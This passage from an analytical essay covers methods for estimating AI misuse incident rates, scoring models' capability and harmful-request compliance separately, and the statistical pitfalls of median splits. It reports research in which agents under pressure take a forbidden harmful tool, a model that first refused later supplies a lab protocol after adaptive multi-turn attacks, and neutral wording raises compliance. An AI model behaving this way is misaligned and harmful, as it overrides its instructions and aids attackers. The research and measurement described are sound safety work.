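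Developers can count sessions and tokens in their own logs, but they mostly publish user counts. OpenAI's figures for weekly ChatGPT users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. These totals cover a product that runs several models, so they don't measure the exposure of any one version.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated rates from such figures by combining ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic, the proportion of its users in the United States and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. They estimated that US users had about 4 million relevant conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots handled about 2.4 million and 4 million of these badly, respectively. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, while their share of conversations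 fell from 60% to about 33%. After allowing for rough uncertainty in the inputs, the researchers estimated a 58.6% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was not.

This method is less helpful for testing synergy because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. That is acceptable for an industry-wide trend, but it removes the differences between models that the test relies on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) likewise plots a ratio of incidents to usage for frontier AI in general, whereas an analyst comparing models would need a ratio for each one.

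Open-weight models that people run privately have no measured exposure, because they run on the user's own machine and the developer has no log of sessions. Hosting sites count downloads, but somebody may download a model and never run it, or copy it to a thousand servers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents, so the numerator is less reliable too.

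In their study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of GitHub users who had starred eight popular tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. That number measures interest in the tools more than use. Leaving out private use is more honest, and companies that host open-weight models on their own servers could still supply session counts for the use they host. But users can strip refusals from open-weight models, so excluding private use would remove many of the systems with the highest misuse propensity.

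### What goes unrecorded

California provides a rare check on press-based records. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly collisions with incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only a weak correlation (r = 0.123). Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised it only to 0.199. Crashes happen in public, but culprits hide fraud and hacking, and embarrassed victims often do too, so press coverage is unlikely to track those any better.

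Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize the role of AI, record the incident and disclose it, and then the database's maintainers have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. Small differences between models at each step compound. If 80% of the remaining incidents involving one model get through each step, 26% reach the database. If 70% do for another model, only 12% reach it, and the first model looks more than twice as dangerous even though the true incident rates are the same.

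The press is more likely to report a scam that uses ChatGPT than one that uses an obscure model, and *Whose Risks Count?* warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Abraham and colleagues adjusted their deepfake counts for worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". A test of synergy would need a similar adjustment for each model, such as one based on monthly searches for its name.

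Developers that look for misuse and publish what they find also appear worse in incident records than those that don't. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, acknowledges that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in its data. Anthropic's 832 accounts are therefore no evidence that people misuse Claude more than a model whose developer publishes nothing.

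This problem is worse because 170 of the attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* have no named model. A developer that catches misuse on its own service knows which model was involved, but a security firm that finds machine-written code on a victim's computer often has to guess. Dropping the unnamed cases would therefore further favour models whose developers disclose little.

Duplicate records can inflate incident counts. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children,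 reports that a single product can generate many incidents, so even distinct records are not always independent.

The opposite error occurs when one record covers a campaign with thousands of victims, as in *The Agent Incident Registry*. The analyst has to choose whether to count campaigns, accounts or victims, and use the same unit for every model.

Reporting delays can also distort the rates. Self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. If misuse reports are nearly that slow, the newest models will have incomplete records. Since these models are often the most capable, capability will look safer than it is unless the analyst leaves out the last few months or corrects for the delay.

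### When detection rises with capability

Suppose that developers watch their stronger models more closely and detect 40% of misuse incidents on them, but only 20% on weaker ones. Suppose also that the true effects of capability and misuse propensity are additive.

| System | True incidents per 10 million sessions | Share detected | Recorded incidents per 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
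| More capability | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| More propensity | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| More of both | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |

Higher propensity actually adds 4 incidents for both the weak and the strong system, so the true additive contrast is zero. In the records, it adds 0.8 incidents for the weak system and 1.6 for the strong one, because developers catch twice as large a share of the strong system's incidents. This better monitoring makes the recorded additive contrast 0.8 and RERI 2 instead of 0, which falsely indicates additive synergy.

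The multiplicative ratio is 0.67 in both columns. Detection that depends only on capability acts like one more step between an attempt and a recorded incident, so it changes the estimated effect of capability but not the product term. The product term does change if detection depends on the combination of traits. If developers detect 60% of incidents on the system with both traits, perhaps because it worries them most, its recorded rate is 4.8 and the multiplicative ratio becomes 1, so the traits would seem not to interact on this scale even though they dampen each other.

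Analysts can seldom measure detection, but they can work out how much it would have to differ to explain away a result. If it differs only by capability, recorded additive synergy disappears when detection on the more capable systems is better by this factor, with all rates taken from the records:

(r₁₁ − r₁₀) ÷ (r₀₁ − r₀₀)

Here that is 1.6 ÷ 0.8, or 2. A twofold difference in detection between a closely watched flagship model and an older one is quite plausible, so synergy of this size in real records would be weak evidence. Synergy that could only be explained by a tenfold difference in detection would be much harder to dismiss.

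### What the new reporting laws will add

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York can fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

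Compulsory reporting would make zeros more informative, because the absence of a legally required report is better evidence that nothing happened than the absence of a news story. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that California's law also creates a public hotline, which could bring in cases that developers miss.

But the laws will capture very little ordinary misuse, so most of the fraud, malware and harassment that belongs in an incident dataset will never be reported to the state. Mengesha and colleagues describe the California and New York laws as limited to catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, at a handful of developers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives New York's threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than fifty deaths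 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, but in 197 of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* the AI only assisted a human.

Outside analysts may not see the incident reports that developers file. New York requires these reports within 72 hours but exempts them from its public records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials compare developers, but it would not help independent researchers do so. Matias and Zhang add that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that its thresholds for training computation fit agents poorly.

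AEI does not list usage figures among the subjects of the three laws. California's rules for self-driving tests are a better example to follow for calculating rates, because they require companies to report mileage as well as collisions. The equivalent for AI models would be a regular count of sessions for each version, including versions with no incidents.

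## Score capability and propensity separately

Besides an incident rate, each model version needs a capability score for how well it can do tasks and a propensity score for how readily it helps with harm. The two scores should come from different evidence. If the capability score drops whenever a model refuses, or the propensity score rises whenever a model writes a better answer, no regression can separate the two traits afterwards.

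### Capability scores

The simplest capability score is the share of test questions a model gets right, but that depends on the questions. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the two-parameter version that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

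Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1 and an 88% chance if a is 2. Analysts can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to put all the questions on one scale.

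Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, used a variant to score 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. They fixed the slope a at 1 for every question, because 12 models are too few to estimate thousands of separate slopes, and set a floor of 25% for guessing among four options. The floor matters for weak models. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 44.0% of the chemistry questions right, a little over half of GPT-5.5's 79.5%, but much of that 44% could be guesswork. On the ability scale the two are 5.3 units apart, the widest gap in the study.

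The same idea works for whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built from nearly 40 of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying model, which places AI capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. The units are arbitrary. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with Human* explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, scores 150. An analyst who reports the effect of "one more unit of capability" should therefore name real models that are about that far apart.

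The ECI has two drawbacks for incident data. Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models, so the index covers smaller models less well, and a test for synergy needs weak models as a baseline. The index also reduces capability to one number. Its four-axis version scores each model on four abilities instead, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, which a single difficulty scale can't represent.

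For incidents in one harm domain, a capability score for that domain is usually better than a combined score, because models have different strengths. In FUSE, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second of the 12 models in chemistry and ninth in biology. A combined science score would overstate its capability for biological misuse and understate it for chemical misuse.

The domain score doesn't have to come from dangerous questions. Only 304 of the FUSE questions covered specific hazards, and ranking the models on those alone gave nearly the same order as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.93). But a domain test is useless if it is too easy. The three models in FUSE's cybersecurity pilot all scored at least 98.7% on its multiple-choice questions, so a general index would separate them better. A general index also makes more sense when the analyst has to pool incidents from many domains.

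### Propensity scores

The obvious measure of misuse propensity, how often a model complies with harmful requests, depends heavily on how the requests are worded. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) tried several sets of cybersecurity prompts on three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 8% of the prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of openly harmful requests. It complied with 64% of the researchers' own requests when they stated the malicious purpose, and 93% when they phrased the requests neutrally, as a careful attacker might.

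Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most compliant of the three models on HarmBench, at 34%, but the least compliant on the neutral prompts, at 90%. Some of the neutral prompts could have come from a system administrator, so complying with them isn't always wrong. But a score based only on blatant requests would miss much of the help attackers can get. The prompts should resemble the requests behind the incidents in the dataset and be the same for every model.

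Item response theory could also score propensity, with compliance treated as the "correct" answer. The difficulty b of a prompt would then be how willing a model must be before it complies, which is high for blatant requests and low for disguised ones. The analyst could score models on the same scale even if they faced different prompts, as long as the sets overlapped.

Single-prompt tests also don't show how a model responds when a user persists. FUSE includes five-round conversations in which an automated attacker adapts to each reply. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused the opening request in 20 characters, which is all a single-prompt test would have recorded, but by the fifth round it was supplying a full laboratory protocol.

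Agent tests give the model tools and a task with several steps. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier benchmarks, AgentHarm and SafeArena, that assign harmful tasks directly and measure both refusal and completion. These measurements are close to what an incident model needs, provided the analyst keeps refusal and completion separate.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) goes further to separate choice from ability. It puts AI agents in 979 workplace scenarios covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI's attempts to copy itself or gain resources). Each agent has a safe tool and a harmful one. The agent is told in its instructions that both tools achieve the same result, and is warned against the harmful one. The harmful tool needs no inputs, so even a weak model can use it.

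The two routes are nominally equal, but the safe tool always returns an error. The agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, where the agent can't fix it. It then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about, for example, deadlines, money or its possible replacement. The agent can give up, but it can finish the task only by using the harmful tool. This helps keep capability out of the score for propensity, because a capable agent can't look safe merely by getting the safe tool to work.

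The PropensityScore is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the harmful tool at any point. Across 12 models, the average rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score under pressure, at 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 79.0%. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, while leaving the warning in place, raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%.

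PropensityBench tests whether an agent takes a forbidden shortcut on an ordinary task. Nobody in its scenarios asks for harm, so its score is a better guide to incidents in which agents cause harm unprompted than to misuse. The main misuse score should come from compliance with harmful requests.

### Many harm scores are already products

Safety benchmarks often give a refusal zero and a harmful answer more points the more useful it is. The average then combines both traits. Jin and colleagues write it out:

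expected harm = share of requests complied with × average severity of the compliant answers

Two invented models show what the average hides.

| | Complies with | Severity when it complies (0–100) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30 | 24 |
| Model B | 30% | 80 | 24 |

Model A often complies but isn't very useful, while model B is useful but often refuses. If attackers find a jailbreak that makes both comply every time, A's score rises to 30 and B's to 80.

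A combined score can also hide synergy in a regression. Suppose the incident rate is proportional to compliance times the quality of the help, so that the traits reinforce each other on the additive scale. If an analyst enters expected harm, which already contains that product, as the "propensity" variable in a model that adds effects, it will predict the rate perfectly. Capability and the product term will explain nothing further, so the analyst will wrongly report that capability doesn't matter and that there is no synergy.

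Jin and colleagues avoid this by reporting the two parts separately, and found a real pair much like the invented one. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all 200 of their open-ended chemistry and biology queries with an average severity of 69.60, so its expected harm was also 69.60. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers, but the rest averaged 77.07, for an expected harm of 68.98. The true gap in severity may be wider, because GPT-4o-mini, the AI judge that graded severity, scored GPT models higher relative to other models than alternative judges did.

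Across all 12 models, severity varied by less than 9 points out of 100, while the share of withheld answers ranged from 0% to 23%. Expected harm therefore correlated strongly with the withheld share (rank correlation −0.92) and only weakly with severity (−0.16). It mostly reflects the refusal rate and is not an even blend of willingness and skill.

Severity given compliance doesn't measure capability alone either. A model may comply but leave out the dangerous details, and FUSE sends such answers to the judge because they don't open with a refusal. A low severity score could then mean that the model couldn't produce a more harmful answer, or that it could but didn't.

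One solution is to test two versions of the same model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to report the dangerous capabilities of a version that never refuses and the safety of the version the public uses. The first result would serve as the capability score, and the public version's compliance with harmful requests as the propensity score. The paper's review found that companies rarely evaluated both versions. An outside analyst without access to a version that never refuses can measure capability on harmless tasks from the same field and use harmful requests only to measure compliance.

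### Propensities that can be too high or too low

In the two-parameter formula, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but with many tendencies, either too much or too little can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the chance of $500, so both choose wrongly.

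Their *bilogistic* model gives each question a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and multiplies two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A × 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−a(θ − b₁)]) × 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−a(b₂ − θ)])

Here θ is the model's position on the tendency, and A scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band. The slope is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near 50% at the limits. In the money example, where θ is risk aversion, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the chance of success is 100% when θ is −1, about 54% at 1 and about 4% at 3.

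Removing the upper limit turns the formula back into the ordinary two-parameter one. That version is probably enough for misuse propensity, since a more willing model should comply with more harmful requests at every level. The band could still matter for whether the help works, because a model that often answers beyond its knowledge may agree to help an attacker and then give confident but wrong answers.

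Adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions only slightly. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict which questions an AI model would answer correctly, first from each question's 18 capability demands and then with propensity demands added. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give 0.5. On six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the test benchmark was left out of training (p = 0.007), with gains for 10 of 12 AI models. When the benchmark was included in training, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

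The type of predictor they used, a random forest, can pick up interactions between variables, but the comparison doesn't reveal whether it found any.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method from four propensities to 28, with 8,376 questions. A second AI model, using the written scoring guide, matched both limits of the intended band for only 30.5% of the questions, though it came within one level of both for 83.2%. The battery covers traits such as altruism, conformity and Machiavellianism, but not compliance with harmful requests, so anyone studying misuse would have to write questions for that.

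### Whether capable models are more willing

If capable models were always willing, or never willing, an analyst would struggle to separate the effects of capability and propensity. The four studies in this table give some idea of how closely the two traits go together. A positive correlation means that more capable models did worse on the harm measure.

| Study | Capability | Harm measure | Models | Correlation |
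|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | LMArena rating | Use of the forbidden tool | 12 | About 0.10, sign unclear |
| Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile* | LMArena rating | Harmfulness of content | Up to 23 | 0.35 |
| Tang and colleagues | Share of each action likely to succeed | More violence or damage than the crime needed | 8 | −0.02 (ranks) |
| Jin and colleagues | Science knowledge | Weak defence over five rounds | 12 | −0.56 (ranks) |

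LMArena rates models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. PropensityBench reports a correlation of 0.10 that is hard to interpret, because a figure caption says it is between capability and propensity while the text says it is between capability and safety, which would reverse the sign. The discrepancy makes little difference because, with 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.64.

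HarmProfile gives the largest positive figure, but its result mostly reflects what models can write once they are writing harmful material. The researchers asked models to prepare test cases for content classifiers, a legitimate-looking job that led all of them to write such material, and then scored what they wrote. The link between capability and harmfulness could be chance (p = 0.149), while the link between capability and the variety of the material was stronger (r = 0.55, p = 0.018). Both are what one would expect if models that write better also write better harmful content.

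VirtualCrime gives the model a criminal role in a text simulation with 40 tasks, such as theft and kidnapping, and so bypasses refusal by design. It measures propensity as the share of runs in which the model does more harm than the crime requires. This share was 18.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models are about equally capable if capability is measured by success per action (85.2% and 84.2%), but not if it is measured by completed crimes (62.2% and 14.2%). Across all eight models, the rank correlation between capability and excessive harm is −0.02 with the first measure and about 0.33 with the second, though eight models are too few for either figure to mean much.

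FUSE comes closest to measuring misuse propensity as defined here, and in its data more knowledgeable models tended to resist misuse better. The evidence is borderline, since one statistical test just excludes a correlation of zero and another (p = 0.062) does not. The relationship is also loose enough to allow useful comparisons between models with similar knowledge. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost identical knowledge scores but differ by 29.7 points on a 100-point defence scale. Together, the four studies suggest that capability is a poor substitute for a propensity score, but they leave open whether the most capable models tend to have somewhat lower misuse propensity.

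### Which version, which domain and which date

The propensity score should describe the system that people actually used, with its safeguards on. In FUSE, Claude Opus 4.5 withheld 23% of its answers to the open-ended queries, but it visibly refused only 3.5%. The rest of the withheld answers came back empty, which suggests that a filter outside the model had blocked them. If those empty replies had been typical compliant answers, the model's expected harm would have risen from 58.27, the lowest of the 12 scores, to 73.02, one of the higher ones.

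A chat app and an API can have different filters, so the analyst should test whichever one the incidents came through. Open-weight models need a second score with their refusals removed, because some users will run them that way.

Both scores should cover the same harm domain as the incidents. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.0 for defence in biology and 82.0 in chemistry, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.2 in biology and 80.1 in chemistry. The field a model knew more about was also the one it defended better in only 3 of the 12 models, so knowing where a model is strong doesn't show where it is well defended.

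The analyst should record the exact model version, test it during the period that the incidents cover, and keep the prompts and settings the same for every model. Developers may tighten refusals after a wave of misuse, and a score taken afterwards would make the version behind those incidents look safer than it was. The analyst should also use one fixed version of each capability index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the group periodically updates the results behind the ECI, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. FUSE's ability scores likewise aren't directly comparable between versions of its question bank unless the versions share some questions.

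## See what sorting systems into high and low groups loses

An analyst who has capability and misuse propensity scores for each system could look for synergy without fitting a regression. The usual shortcut is to split each score at its median, labeling the half of the systems above it "high" and the half below it "low". Combining the two splits produces four groups, whose incident rates can be used to calculate the additive contrast and the multiplicative ratio.

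Grouping gives four incident rates, which fit in a small table that anyone can read, and people already talk about "capable" and "compliant" systems as if they were types. But *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) points out that grouping assumes a shape for the relationship, even though it seems not to. The incident rate would have to stay flat up to the cut, jump, and stay flat again.

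MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, found two-group splits in 110 of 958 articles from three psychology journals, and only a fifth of those 110 gave a reason. Epidemiologists group variables more often, but into finer groups. Turner, Dobson and Pocock (2010), in *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, found grouping in 50 of 58 articles, mostly into three to five groups, and none relied on two groups alone.

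### What a median split throws away

Suppose four systems score 20, 49, 51 and 90 for capability, and each has 1 misuse incident per 10 million sessions for every 10 points, giving rates of 2, 4.9, 5.1 and 9. A cut at 50 puts the first two in a low group with an average rate of 3.45, and the other two in a high group with an average of 7.05. Using these averages makes the systems scoring 49 and 51 look 3.6 incidents apart, although their rates differ by only 0.2. It also hides the difference of 3.9 between the systems scoring 51 and 90.

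For a normally distributed score, we can work out the loss exactly. Rescale the score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and code the low group as −1 and the high group as +1. Multiplying the score by its code gives the score's absolute value. The correlation between the two is therefore the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, show that the score's correlation with a normally distributed outcome shrinks by the same factor:

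correlation after the split = √(2/π) × original correlation

Explained variance, the share of the variation in the outcome that the score accounts for, is the square of the correlation. A median split therefore leaves 2/π of it, or about 64%. In MacCallum and colleagues' example, the true correlation is 0.40 and a study of 50 people has an 84% chance of detecting it. A median split lowers that chance to 63%, the same as in a study of 32 people that uses the original scores. Cutting further from the middle loses more explained variance. A cut one standard deviation from the mean leaves only about 44% of it.

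Splitting loses even more information about an interaction. If the two scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated, each split multiplies the product term's correlation with the outcome by 0.80. The four-group comparison therefore keeps only about 41% of the variance that the interaction explains. For a weak interaction, splitting 100 systems into groups provides about as much information as analyzing 41 systems with their continuous scores.

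Such losses also occur in real data. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) describes a model of outcomes in a liver disease that used blood bilirubin levels. The model explained 31% more of the variation when bilirubin was kept continuous than when it was split at the median.

Splitting a rough score into high and low groups makes it less reliable, although some researchers defend the practice because they think such a score can separate high from low even if it can't support finer distinctions. MacCallum and colleagues tested this with simulated scores whose reliability, the share of their variance that reflects the trait and not error, was 0.80. After a median split, reliability fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true score. The split leaves the original error in place and adds more by ignoring real differences within each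 group.

A stronger result after splitting systems into high and low groups doesn't justify the split, because it can arise by chance. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.10, and splitting raised the sample correlation in 41% of them.

### False effects and false synergy

Splitting two correlated scores into high and low groups can create effects that don't exist as well as weaken real ones, so a finding that survives the split is not necessarily more convincing.

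MacCallum and colleagues built a sample of 100 cases in which two predictors had a correlation of 0.50 with each other, but only the first affected the outcome. Regression on the original scores gave the second predictor a coefficient of exactly zero. After both predictors were split at the median, the second appeared to have a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02). If the first predictor were capability and the second misuse propensity, systems in the "high capability" group would still vary widely in capability. Those with higher propensity would also tend to be more capable, so some of capability's effect would look like an effect of propensity.

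Splitting only one score may not help. For the same three correlations, the false partial correlation between the second predictor and the outcome, by Vargha and colleagues' formulas, is about 0.12 when the analyst splits both scores and about 0.17 when the analyst splits only the first. Splitting only the second creates no false effect here, because the analyst can still adjust fully for the first, which is the one that matters.

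False interactions can arise in much the same way. According to MacCallum and colleagues, the psychologists Scott Maxwell and Harold Delaney showed in 1993 that splitting two predictors at their medians can make a curved effect of one look like an interaction between them.

A small invented example shows both problems. Eight equally used systems have capability scores of 1 to 8 and, in the same order, propensity scores of 4, 3, 2, 8, 1, 7, 6 and 5. The two scores have a modest correlation of 0.36. Propensity has no effect on incidents. In the "straight line" column, the incident rate equals the capability score, and in the "curve" column it equals the square of that score.

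| Group after median splits | Capability scores | Average rate, straight line | Average rate, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability, low propensity | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Low capability, high propensity | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| High capability, low propensity | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| High capability, high propensity | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 49.7 |

With the straight line, high propensity seems to add 2 incidents at both levels of capability, although its true effect is zero. With the curve, the additive contrast is 49.7 − 25 − 16 + 4.7, or about 13. An analyst would report strong synergy between capability and propensity, even though propensity has no effect. A regression that allowed for the curve would find no effect of propensity.

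The error can also be in the opposite direction. If we reverse the propensity scores so that the more capable systems tend to be less willing, the contrast becomes −13. Jin and colleagues' data tend toward this pattern, so a median split could hide real synergy as easily as it could produce a false appearance of it.

Splitting scores into high and low groups can create a false interaction even when the underlying effects are linear. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* (Thoresen, 2019) proves this for two normally distributed scores cut at the same point. The false interaction appears unless the scores are uncorrelated, the cut is at the median, or a special case applies, such as equal and opposite effects.

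Thoresen's simulations suggest that the direction of the spurious interaction depends on how the scores are distributed. With a correlation of 0.5 and cuts at the 80th percentile, normal scores gave a spurious negative interaction about a quarter the size of each predictor's own effect. Skewed scores, with many low values and a few very high ones, gave a spurious positive interaction about half the size of each effect when cut at the 60th percentile. Propensity scores could well be skewed like this if most systems refuse nearly everything and a few refuse very little.

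### The defence of median splits

Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, argue that critics have overstated the danger of median splits. They note that Maxwell and Delaney's demonstration used 16 cases and a predictor almost identical to the outcome (r = 0.996). In their own simulations, splitting one predictor did not inflate the other's effect when the two were uncorrelated. When the correlation was 0.5, the other predictor's average coefficient rose from 0.199 to 0.242. They call such increases very small, but this one is more than a fifth of the original coefficient.

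A reply, *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015), disputed Iacobucci and colleagues' arguments and reported technical errors in their simulations. They answered in *The median split* (2015) that median splits remain acceptable when the predictors are uncorrelated.

Even if Iacobucci and colleagues are right, their defence of sorting into high and low groups doesn't carry over well to AI incidents. It fits experiments best, because randomly assigning people to conditions should make the condition unrelated to their traits. Nobody randomly assigns capability and misuse propensity to deployed systems. Iacobucci and colleagues also suggest using a larger sample to make up for lost statistical power, but an analyst can't recruit more AI models.

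### Cut points that move

A median depends on which systems are in the dataset. Suppose six models score 40, 45, 50, 60, 65 and 70 for capability. The median is 55, so the models scoring 60, 65 and 70 are "high". A year later, developers have released four more models, scoring 75, 80, 85 and 90. The median is now 67.5, and the models scoring 60 and 65 have become "low" without any change in their abilities or incident records. Studies from the two years could report different effects of "high capability" even if the true relationship had stayed the same. Altman and Royston warn that varying medians make medical studies hard to compare, and the problem is worse in AI because the capabilities of the leading models increase so quickly.

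Fixing the cut at 55 would keep the labels stable, but before long nearly every new model would be in the high group.

Analysts may also be tempted to try several cuts. With nine possible cuts on each score, there are 81 ways to form the four groups. Altman and Royston say that researchers should never pick the cut with the smallest p-value, because doing so exaggerates the difference between groups, makes the confidence interval too narrow and often produces a false positive. Corrected methods can control the false positive rate, but they still ignore differences between systems in the same group.

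Two reasonable ways of grouping the same data can give different results, even when researchers don't deliberately search among cutoffs. Turner and colleagues describe a Japanese study of formaldehyde and allergic disorders in pregnant women. Comparing the most exposed tenth with everyone else gave an odds ratio of 2.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 5.01, which just excludes 1, the value for no effect. A test for trend across four groups gave p = 0.08. A reader who saw only one of these results could misjudge the strength of the evidence.

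### When groups are defensible

Groups make sense if the systems fall into distinct types. Whether a model's weights are public, for example, is already a category, so it needs no cutoff. MacCallum and colleagues also accept a split when many cases pile up at one extreme, as when a survey asks how many cigarettes people smoke a day and most smoke none. If most systems complied with none of the harmful requests in a test, an analyst could reasonably separate them from the rest, though it would be better to keep the others' individual scores than to merge them into one group.

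*Breaking up is Hard to Do* (Streiner, 2002) also allows a split when the relationship is nonlinear. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because two groups can't show whether a curve bends, flattens or turns back down.

A cut is also reasonable when a rule depends on it. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra monitoring for every model that scores at least 70 for capability. The developer would want to compare incident rates on either side of 70. But the difference would reflect both capability and the policy, and the monitored models might even look worse because more of their incidents are detected.

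The most common good use of grouping is to present results after a continuous analysis. MacCallum and colleagues suggest plotting the fitted relationship for one predictor at the other's mean and at one standard deviation above and below it. Here that would give three curves of incident rate against capability, for systems with low, average and high misuse propensity. The analyst could add the observed rates in four or five groups, with the number of systems and incidents in each. Altman and Royston note that four or five groups lose much less information than two. Grouping can also help check the shape of an interaction, as the binning estimator does.

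### Test for a threshold

Someone who believes that misuse rises sharply above a certain capability score should test that belief before using the score to divide systems into groups. The threshold has to explain something in the data that a smooth relationship doesn't, because any steadily rising relationship would also produce a higher incident rate above the cut.

If there is a reason to expect the threshold at a particular score c, the analyst can add it to the continuous model:

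log(rate) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂P + b₃CP + b₄H + b₅HP

The new variable H is 1 for systems with a capability score of at least c and 0 for the others. The coefficient b₄ measures any jump in the rate at c when propensity is zero, and b₅ would be positive if propensity suddenly mattered more above c. The analyst should test b₄ and b₅ together against a model without them. That simpler model should also allow for curves, or a bend in the relationship could be mistaken for a jump. One way to do this is with a generalized additive model (GAM), which estimates the shape of each relationship from the data.

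If nobody knows where the threshold should be, the analyst has to search for it and account for how easily a search can find one by chance. One way is to find the cut that most improves the fit, then simulate many datasets from the smooth model, which has no threshold, and run the same search on each. If 20% of the simulated datasets show an improvement at least as large as the real one, the evidence for a threshold is weak.

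*Proposal of a general framework to categorize continuous predictor variables* (2024) describes two older ways to choose a cut. In 1982, Miller and Siegmund proposed choosing the cut with the largest chi-squared statistic, which is also the one with the smallest p-value. In 1996, Faraggi and Simon added cross-validation, choosing the cut on one part of the data and judging it on another. Cross-validation guards against a cut that works only by luck, but a cut can pass even when the outcome rises smoothly with the predictor.

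Whether systems form two clusters is a separate question from whether incidents jump at a particular score, since capability scores could form two clusters with no jump between them, or incidents could jump in the middle of a single cluster. Analysts can test for clusters by fitting a mixture model and checking whether two overlapping distributions describe the scores better than one.

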